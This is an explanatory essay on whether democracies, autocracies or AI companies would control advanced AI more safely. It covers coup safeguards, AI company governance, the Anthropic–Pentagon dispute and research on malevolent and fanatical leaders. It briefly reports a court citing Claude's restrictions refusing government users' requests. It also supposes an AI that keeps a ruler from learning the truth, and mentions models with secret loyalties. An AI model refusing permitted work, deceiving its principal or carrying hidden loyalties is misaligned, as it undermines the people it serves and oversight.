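| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Secret loyalties and weaknesses common to every system | Democracy, if the companies are really independent |
| Audits of models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | Either, though outside auditors can publish more freely in a democracy |
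| Computer security that works even against senior executives | Tampering with models | Either |
| Powerful AI for legislators and watchdogs as well as the executive | Exclusive access | Democracy |

Every ruler wants protection from disloyal generals and engineers, so an autocracy might adopt audits and computer security as eagerly as a democracy, or more so. But protecting the public from the ruler requires somebody who can make the ruler accept limits. Democracies have legislatures, courts and private companies that can do this, which gives them an advantage if those institutions are willing to use their power.

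A determined leader could still remove many of the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also expects that many potential plotters would try to seize power only if it looked easy. This is plausible, but the safeguards also have drawbacks. AI that is too quick to refuse orders would be less useful in a war, and some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security research. A government that believed it was losing a race would be tempted to drop the safeguards.

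### Could the United States win and lose its democracy?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to develop AGI could destroy the system it was meant to protect. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would.

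Katzke and Futerman argue that AI able to defeat any foreign army would give the people running it similar power at home. Those people might be a company, a project director or part of the national security establishment, and the survival of democracy would depend on their goodwill. To prevent this, the AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Working out how to design and oversee such a system would take time, public debate and ideas from political philosophy as well as engineering. But a race would force the project to move fast and in secret, so they think American democracy would probably not survive a US victory. If nobody can find a way to limit such power, they write, the best remaining hope may be an enlightened despot.

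The original Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample. It was so secret that Harry Truman learned what it was building only after he became president, yet Congress put nuclear technology under a civilian commission in 1946 and American democracy survived. But a government can't use an atomic bomb to arrest senators or run a tax office, and it could use superintelligence to do both, so the comparison offers limited reassurance.

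Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on AI giving its owner a sudden and overwhelming lead. If progress were gradual and several companies and countries kept up, no small group would have so much power over its own country. But no country would dominate the world either, so it would matter less which one was ahead. Which country leads therefore matters most in the same scenario that most endangers a democratic winner's own institutions.

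### What happens when the state no longer needs its citizens?

A democracy could also decay without a coup if AI reduced the state's need for citizens' work, taxes and military service, because that need has given citizens part of their power. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and the elected government fled. Millions of Germans went on strike and officials refused to cooperate, which left the plotters unable to run the country, and the coup collapsed within days. With an AI workforce, the plotters could have kept the trains, banks and ministries working.

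Taxes matter for a similar reason. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes on individuals, so it has a financial interest in keeping them employed. If AI did most of the work, that money would have to come from the companies that own the AI. Forethought warns that leaders would then have less economic reason to care whether ordinary people prospered, and that citizens would find it harder to resist a leader who was dismantling democracy. People would still have the vote, which might be enough to protect them in normal times, but their loss of leverage would matter most if somebody tried to take the vote away.

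Oil provides an imperfect test. An oil state can pay its bills without taxing its people much, and many political scientists believe this makes dictatorships last longer, an effect they call the resource curse. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such effect when they used data from 1800 onwards and statistical methods that allow for permanent differences between countries. They concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

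Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect had changed over time. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. The difference was fivefold when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person counted as oil producers. Andersen and Ross also criticised the count of 53 countries because it had no comparison group. Many oil states had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

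Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the fields or renegotiated the contracts, and dictators could use the profits to keep taxes low and reward supporters. If AI works the same way, much will depend on whether its profits go to governments or stay with companies, although very rich companies would pose their own political problem.

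The oil evidence suggests that AI wealth would help existing dictatorships survive, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI wealth would bring down a rich democracy with strong institutions. Canada and the United States have produced a lot of oil for decades and stayed democratic, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found any. Venezuela's democracy, which dated from 1958, did collapse, though oil was only one of the reasons. Oil is also a weaker substitute for citizens than AI would be, because the soldiers and police it pays for can still refuse an order.

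### How secure are democracies now?

Democracy was already declining in many countries before AI had any of these effects. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21% of the world's people live in countries it rates as free, down from 46% two decades earlier. Most of that fall comes from India, which Freedom House downgraded in 2021.

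V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell from 0.75 out of 1 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, by far the country's largest one-year fall since the data begin in 1789. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. According to Nord and colleagues, the score for Congress's checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The decline in Congress's score is worrying because many safeguards against AI-enabled coups need a legislature that is willing to investigate the president.

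Other ratings fell much less. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, three fewer than the year before, and still rates it as free. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered the country's score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, according to a Pew Research Center comparison. Part of the difference may be because V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, where most of the damage occurred.

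All these ratings depend on human judgement. V-Dem usually asks at least five experts to score each feature of a country's politics, then combines their answers with a statistical model. The model's range for the American score in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62. V-Dem's experts re-score a country's elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 presidential election. The 2026 midterm elections, which Nord and colleagues call decisive, can affect only later scores.

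Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspect that experts have become too gloomy about democracy. They looked for signs of decline in facts that need little interpretation, and found that ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Leaders have not become more likely to evade term limits either. More journalists are in prison than in the early 2000s, but fewer are killed because of their work. They accept that democracy could be eroding in ways these facts don't show, but think that claim needs better evidence.

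Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this suspicion on 334 of V-Dem's own experts. They asked half the experts about democracy worldwide before asking about the country they knew best. On a scale from 0 (a large decline) to 1 (a large improvement), this group rated their own countries 0.31 on average and the other group rated theirs 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thinking about the world first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants. The experiment could have missed a modest bias, and only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part.

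General pessimism can't easily explain the American result, because V-Dem's scores for most other countries barely changed that year. Political bias might explain some of it, since American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats. But Freedom House also recorded a decline, and the 12-point fall in its US score over two decades happened under presidents of both parties. The size of the latest drop is disputed, but the democracy most likely to win the AI race has weaker checks on its leader than it had a few years ago.

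Democracies can also recover. Voters in Brazil, Poland and Mauritius removed governments that had been weakening democratic institutions, and Mauritius regained its status as a democracy in 2025 after losing it two years earlier. Zambia also recovered but has since slipped back. These recoveries were possible because leaders could still lose an election and had to leave office when they did, but a leader whose army and police were machines might never have to leave.

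### How do yearly risks add up?

If nobody can undo a capture, even a small yearly risk of capture becomes serious over time. If the risk is 1% every year, a democracy has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 years (0.99^100) and about a 1% chance of surviving 459 years.

Historical data give a rough idea of a democracy's yearly risk of collapse without advanced AI. Freedom House rated 87 countries as free in 2005, and 76 of them stayed free for the next 20 years, a loss of about 0.67% a year. This rate probably overstates the risk for the United States, because many of those countries were poorer or newer democracies, and a country that stops being free does not always become a dictatorship. Treisman's model, which predicts the collapse of democracies mainly from their wealth and political history, gives a much lower risk. According to an article on the political science site Good Authority,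 its estimate for the United States was up to almost 1 in 25 a year in the nineteenth century, and less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 (Treisman's upper figure for the United States in 2016) | 97% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.67% (countries rated free in 2005) | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |

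Treisman's estimate predates the decline of 2025. It also depends on rich countries with a long history of democracy staying as safe as they have been. They have probably been safe partly because their rulers have depended on large numbers of educated people. Advanced AI could make such a country richer but less stable.

Autocracies can become democracies too. One with a 1% chance of doing so each year would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. But if AI made dictatorships permanent and left democracies open to capture, nearly all countries would eventually be dictatorships, and it would hardly matter whether a democracy or an autocracy had won the AI race.

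This reasoning assumes that the risk stays constant, but safeguards could reduce it. Auditors could get better at finding secret loyalties, legislatures could learn to supervise military AI, and a democracy could eventually build free elections into the machines that enforce its laws. If the risk begins at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the democracy has about a 75% chance of surviving forever. If it begins at 5% and falls at the same rate, the chance is only about 23%. In both cases, about half the total risk comes in the first 20 years, when the safeguards would be newest and a government that feared losing the race would have the most reason to skip them.

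## Do AI companies make "democratic control" a misnomer?

For now, "democratic control" is largely a misnomer. Private companies, not elected officials, decide what the strongest American models are trained to do, who may use them and which ones the public sees. Voters can influence those decisions only by electing a government that regulates the companies, and American governments have so far regulated them lightly.

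Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that different people can have it at different levels. An AI company decides how its model should respond to a question about explosives, while Congress could decide whether anyone may build such a model. If the government is able and willing to use that power, a country can have democratic control of AI even though companies make the everyday decisions.

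### Who decides inside the companies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest American models. Their employees set the terms for customers, plan releases and write the principles that guide training. Directors can overrule these employees, so it matters who can replace the directors.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers got almost no say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. When the founders agree, they can therefore outvote all other shareholders on these matters. The share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Partners such as Amazon and Google mainly own non-voting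 shares.

A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors and is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

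At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the board. A special share would preserve this control even if the foundation sold its 26% stake (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but does not appoint the board. But formal powers may matter little in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

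A few companies also own most of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although its data do not cover every owner. AI developers depend heavily on companies like these. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Amazon and Google may therefore have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers probably do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but could take a much larger share within a few years.

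Regulators mostly require the companies to provide information. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei calls these "transparency laws" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They do not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. State officials can also intervene in a company's structure, as California did when OpenAI changed its nonprofit status, and courts can rule on harm after it has happened.

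### Models that only the companies can use

The public cannot use the most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Researchers inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

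That might be the cautious choice, but it would give a few executives sole use of the world's most capable AI, one of the conditions that could make a coup possible. It would also go against Altman's stated position in June 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that he argued AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments.

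Outsiders would also have to rely on the companies to tell them what the models could do. A company would have good reason to announce that an unreleased model was very good at mathematics, but less reason to announce that it was equally good at hacking or political strategy.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but in both cases the company still makes the decision.

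### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, and Claude ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

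Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. His department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the label barred military contractors from using Claude.

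Anthropic won one court case and lost another because the government had made two parallel designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company. The measures she struck down included telling contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

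In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority cited the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute between the two sides over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The judges held that the president and the defence secretary must balance such risks.

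Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

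Anthropic's supporters can reasonably see its refusal as a private check on the state. "Any lawful use" covers a lot, because American law has not caught up with AI. Amodei points out that the government is allowed to buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. People who worked on earlier surveillance programmes could refuse to take part or leak documents, and a supplier can provide a similar check by refusing to supply the software.

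But voters did not elect Anthropic's founders and cannot replace them. If Congress allows a kind of surveillance, or fails to forbid it, voters can elect a different Congress. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide during a war which targets its missiles could hit. Even though Amodei's limits may be wise, another company might set unwise ones.

Judge Lin's distinction deals with much of this conflict. A company that declines to sell something is not governing anyone, as long as the government can buy from someone else. But that also makes a company's refusal a weak check on the government, because it fails as soon as one capable competitor agrees to sell. The designation is more worrying than the lost contract, since suppliers will soon stop refusing a government that can cripple them for it.

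The surveillance limit protects only Americans. According to The Decoder, Amodei thinks a democracy's mass surveillance is illegitimate against its own people but legitimate against autocratic adversaries. A ban on autonomous weapons would protect foreigners too, but otherwise the company's limits have much the same gap as American law.

### How the Chinese party controls companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, China's most famous businessman, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, in what would have been the largest such sale ever. Ten days after the speech, and two days before trading was due to start, the authorities stopped the sale. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators made Ant restructure. Ma gave up control of the company in 2023,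 and regulators fined it almost $1 billion later that year.

The public had something to gain from stopping the share sale. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, and banks had put up nearly all the money, so Ant would have lost little if borrowers failed to repay. Many Western regulators would have worried about that too. But Chinese regulators had approved the sale only weeks earlier, and the loans had not changed since. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the sale, and that some of Ant's investors had links to political families that might challenge him. No Chinese newspaper could investigate whether that was the real reason, and Ant did not fight the decision in court.

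The case shows that the party can restrain a very powerful company, and that it does so when its own authority is at stake. Protecting that authority sometimes also protects the public. If an AI company threatened to cause a disaster, Beijing could probably stop it faster than Washington could. Party control protects people from companies, but they have no comparable protection from the party. Its power also means that no Chinese company could do what Anthropic did. A 2017 law requires organisations to help with state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

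The American government also tried to punish a company that refused to cooperate. The difference is that Anthropic sued, won part of what it wanted, kept criticising the government and went public in the same year.

### Would rule by a company be as bad?

Amodei ranks AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian states, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, are that the companies control large data centres, understand the models better than anyone else, and in some cases can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. He thinks they could even use their products to brainwash people.

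A company today is still much less dangerous than an authoritarian government. It has no army and cannot imprison its critics, its customers can switch to a competitor, and a court can order it to stop. People in Xinjiang had none of these protections from the police.

Some of the protections are weaker than they look. Leaving is easy for a person who uses a chatbot at home, but much harder for someone whose employer, bank or police force has chosen the model. Competition disappears if one company gets far enough ahead. People can't easily sue over something a company has kept secret. Companies can also spend money to influence the laws that are supposed to restrain them. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial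 backing" for its own proposals.

Amodei mentions the British East India Company, which shows what can happen when a company escapes these limits. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and taxed and governed much of India. When famine killed millions in Bengal around 1770, the company kept collecting land tax. Its shareholders lived in a country with a parliament, courts and a lively press, but its subjects had no vote and could not choose another ruler. Parliament tightened its supervision in stages but did not end the company's rule until 1858.

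For the people under it, this was authoritarian rule, even though the ruler was a company. Companies are milder now mainly because states have power over them, so corporate control of AI is compatible with democratic control as long as the state remains stronger than the companies and answers to voters. A company with AI good enough to overpower the state would itself have authoritarian control of AI, whatever country it came from.

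### Public authority over the laboratories

Amodei proposes a system like the one for aircraft, in which regulators can ground an unsafe plane. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model. It could do so only for those four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. He argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, so each needs checks on its power.

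The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that would mainly hurt open models and limit competition. Amodei's testing rule would spare most small developers because it applies only above a threshold of computing power. But it could stop a large company from releasing a model for anyone to download.

Much would depend on how much the government had to prove. If it had to show a court that catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, it could rarely block an unreleased one.

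But there are also good reasons not to make blocking too easy. An administration that could ban any model it disliked would have had a much stronger weapon against Anthropic than the supply chain label, and could have demanded political favours from every other developer. Having a court review each decision would guard against this, and the court would not have to require proof of imminent catastrophe.

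A law that covers only releases would not cover the models that most worry the companies' own employees. A company could keep such a model unreleased and use it for research, trading or lobbying without ever needing approval. Public authority would therefore have to cover training and internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is prepared to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators who reported to the government would at least tell it which models existed, which it must know before it can block them.

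## Do autocracies put more dangerous people in charge?

Autocracies probably put dangerous people in charge more often than democracies do, but the evidence for this is weak. A stronger reason to worry about an autocrat's character is that nobody may be able to stop or replace him. That would make autocracy riskier even if democracies elected equally dangerous people.

### Four malevolent traits

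Psychologists who study harmful personalities focus on four traits. Machiavellian people deceive and manipulate others for their own gain and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous, feel little guilt and are often impulsive or violent. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. All four are matters of degree, and many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment, but few have these traits to an extreme degree. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent only if they have at least some of the traits very strongly.

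Researchers usually measure these traits with interviews or self-report questionnaires, and a clever liar can cheat on both. The best-known test for psychopathy, a 20-item checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, also mixes items on cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt with items on impulsiveness and poor planning. Much of the research uses prisoners, who tend to be impulsive. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are cruel but self-controlled, so they stay out of prison and have no reason to see a psychiatrist. Asking former colleagues helps, unless the person has charmed or bribed them.

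### Why such people might reach the top

Althaus and Baumann begin with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the hanging of men who had tried to kill him. People like this may be unusually likely to gain power because they want it more than others. They also have an advantage in violent contests for power, where anyone reluctant to murder or betray rivals is likely to lose.

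In 1924, the year Lenin died, the Soviet Politburo had seven full members. By the end of 1940 Stalin was the only one still alive. His police had shot four of the others, one had killed himself facing arrest, and a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky in Mexico. Some of the men Stalin defeated were also ruthless, but the most ruthless man had the advantage in the struggle for power.

This reasoning applies best to revolutions, civil wars and purges. Hereditary monarchs are born into power, so Althaus and Baumann expect them to be about as malevolent as everyone else. They also list autocrats who seem to have been fairly benevolent, including Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mikhail Gorbachev. A modern Chinese official rises through decades of postings and performance reviews, and does not normally need to kill anyone. But a long career in a secretive bureaucracy may suit patient, self-controlled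 manipulators, who are the hardest malevolent people to detect.

Althaus and Baumann fear that a ruler like Stalin could use obedient AI to control the world permanently, leaving nobody to restrain his cruelty. They also expect malevolent leaders to make threats more readily and be less willing to compromise, making conflicts between powerful AI-armed states more likely to end in disaster.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war and extremism, is "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. They also think that extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than individual personalities.

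### Rating strongmen from a distance

The most relevant measurements come from *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020), which compared 14 "autocrats" with 143 other candidates in 81 national elections between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars of politics rated the candidates, with about six per candidate. The ratings covered narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but not sadism.

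| Average score, from 0 to 4 | 14 strongmen | 143 other candidates | The 59 others on the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

Nai and Toros put the gaps between the strongmen and all other candidates at 0.67 standard deviations for psychopathy, 0.58 for narcissism and 0.51 for Machiavellianism. A standard deviation measures how much candidates typically differ from one another. Their formula assumes the two groups are the same size, but one has 14 people and the other 143, so it understates the gaps. After correcting for this, the gaps are about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, which are large.

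These gaps do not show that autocracies choose worse leaders. All 14 strongmen came to power through elections, and the sample has nobody from China or North Korea. It includes Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but also Donald Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and the Italian party leader Matteo Salvini, whose countries were democracies. So the study mostly compares different kinds of elected politician. In addition, Nai and Toros chose the 14 because observers commonly described them as autocrats, and journalists may be more likely to describe politicians that way if they seem arrogant and callous.

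Most of the raters had presumably never met the candidates they were judging, and they scored each trait from only two statements, such as whether the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive". Their scores might be too high for a politician who cultivates a tough image and too low for a skilled manipulator who seems pleasant.

The scholars who rated the candidates placed themselves, on average, slightly left of centre, which may also have affected the scores. The psychopathy gap shrinks from 0.90 points to 0.50 when the comparison is only with other right-wing candidates. Either the scholars were harsher on politicians they disagreed with, or right-wing candidates really did differ from the rest, and the data don't show which. The same bias could explain part of the remaining gap, since many scholars dislike strongmen even more than ordinary conservatives. Nai and Toros think the bias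 is modest, partly because undergraduates rated selected politicians much as the scholars did, but students may share their professors' politics.

Even if the ratings are accurate, they do not reflect very well on democracy. Trump had the highest scores for narcissism and Machiavellianism, and Nai elsewhere calls him an "outlier among the outliers". Emmanuel Macron, whom nobody in the study classed as an autocrat, scored above 3.5 for narcissism. Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern scored somewhat lower on the dark traits, according to a summary by ASCoR (2020), the University of Amsterdam's communication research school.

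Voters do not seem to screen out such people reliably. In *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, Nai (2019) examined 122 candidates in 55 elections, and those whom experts rated higher on psychopathy tended to win more votes. If the experts gave their ratings after the results were known, as they did for the study of strongmen, winning may have made candidates look more ruthless, which could explain part of the link.

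### Selection, constraint and the effect of power

The harm rulers do depends on who gets to the top, what others can stop them from doing, and how power changes them.

Democracies are probably somewhat better at keeping dangerous people out of power. Journalists and opponents scrutinise candidates for years and have every reason to dig up past misconduct, and winning an election does not usually require killing people. But people are bad at recognising malevolence, even in someone they have met, and most voters never meet the candidates. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler and trusted him for far too long, and Harry Truman met Stalin and thought he would keep his agreements.

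Democracy has a clearer advantage in constraining its leaders. Suppose that one leader in twenty, in either kind of regime, would commit an atrocity if he could. If courts, colleagues and voters stop nine out of ten such leaders in a democracy, but an autocrat's colleagues stop only half, then 0.5% of democratic leaders and 2.5% of autocrats will commit one, a fivefold difference even though the autocrats are no worse as people. Jones and Olken found that economic growth often changed after autocrats died, but not detectably after democratic leaders did, which fits this pattern.

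In 1972 Richard Nixon's staff gave the head of the IRS a list of political opponents to investigate. The IRS chief locked the list in his safe and did nothing with it. Two years later Nixon resigned to avoid impeachment. Nixon may have been as vindictive as many dictators, but he depended on officials who could refuse him and a Congress that could remove him. An AI tax inspector built to obey the president would have started the audits. If AI weakened the limits in the example above until they stopped only half of dangerous democratic leaders, the difference between the regimes would disappear.

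Frequent elections could become a disadvantage if any leader could use AI to make his power permanent, because one bad election could then be irreversible. Over 40 years, a democracy that changes its leader every eight years has five leaders, while an autocracy whose rulers last 20 years has two. If one leader in twenty is dangerous in both systems, the chance of getting at least one dangerous leader is 23% in the democracy and 10% in the autocracy. This difference matters little as long as voters can remove a bad leader.

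Power may also make people worse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested this in 2015 with games in which leaders could take more money for themselves by reducing the total for their group. Leaders with more followers and more options did so more often, and having an honest personality at the start did not protect them. Real dictators have far more power, keep it for decades and hear few objections, so the effect on them could be much larger. But games played for small sums are weak evidence about dictators like Stalin, and some tyrants were fanatics before they took office. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he became chancellor.

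### Founders and chief executives

Nobody elects the head of an AI company, so voters have no chance to reject a dangerous one. Founders choose themselves, and investors decide which of them get money. Narcissists are bold, make grand promises and have great self-confidence, which probably helps them persuade investors.

Some evidence suggests that malevolent traits are more common among senior managers. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 corporate professionals in 2010 and found that eight, about 4%, scored high enough for researchers to class them as psychopaths, compared with a common estimate of about 1% for the general public. Nai and Toros cite another study, of more than 300 white-collar workers, that found more psychopathy at the upper levels of companies. But the 4% figure is based on only eight people, and ordinary managers may not resemble the founders of AI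 companies. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, say that some leaders of AI companies have shown "erratic judgment or questionable character", but do not name them or give measurements.

A founder with voting control has fewer constraints inside his company than an elected president has in office. Shareholders cannot vote him out, he has no term limit, and even his board may be unable to remove him, as OpenAI's board found when it tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Outside the company he is much weaker than a dictator, mainly because the state can still stop him. His employees can also leave for a competitor, which few dictators' officials can safely do.

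Power could affect founders the same way it affects politicians, especially founders who become extremely rich and stay in charge for decades. So a company chief may be no safer than an autocrat in terms of who gets the job and how power changes them.

### Ideological fanaticism

A ruler can also be dangerous because he sincerely believes in a terrible cause. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Fanatics need not be malevolent in the psychological sense. Many are ready to die for their cause, unlike psychopaths, who usually act in their own interest. But the leaders of fanatical movements are often malevolent as well, and leading such a movement gives a narcissist millions of followers who cannot see his faults.

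Althaus and colleagues attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, and less than 3% to democracies. They are unsure how to classify many events and left out accidental famines. They link fanaticism to autocracy by arguing that fanatics cannot accept that people they consider evil should have votes and rights, so fanatics who gain power try to abolish democracy.

Fanaticism is especially worrying if AI makes rulers' values last. Some people hope that even a bad ruler would choose a good future if AI helped him learn more and think more carefully. This could work for a selfish ruler who was merely ignorant or short-sighted. But a fanatic may regard doubt as a sin, and may think that becoming a better person means being more obedient to his holy book or party.

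Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocrat who gets superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work had been pointless crimes. If the AI's task was to serve his deepest wishes, it might keep him from learning this, or even change the world to fit his beliefs.

Althaus and colleagues accept that many fanatics can reform, and a lot of young Chinese who persecuted their teachers in the 1960s later regretted it. Fanatical hatred also often depends on factual errors, such as belief in a Jewish conspiracy, which good evidence could correct. But a ruler who controls all the information around him may never drift away from his movement and meet people who disagree with it, as a follower can.

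The argument applies less well to China than to some other autocracies. Among authoritarian states, Althaus and colleagues consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical. Together these three have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, and none is close to leading in AI. Althaus and colleagues think the CCP replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic government long ago, though it still enforces ideological conformity. They guess that only 5 to 25% of its members are true believers. In one survey, 40% of members believed in feng shui, which conflicts with Marxism.

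Democracies can also serve fanatical causes. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people in a campaign against communists, and American diplomats gave the army lists of names.

### Who would create a hell?

Althaus and colleagues also surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how many would want others to suffer forever. One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, humanity should create it to punish all evil people. Two others asked about building a system that would cause unbearable pain forever to people who deserved it.

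The researchers counted people as consistent supporters only if they agreed with one of these statements, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Depending on the statement, about 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14% of Americans qualified. Most Chinese are not religious, so the result surprised some people who had expected belief in eternal punishment to be a danger mainly in religious societies.

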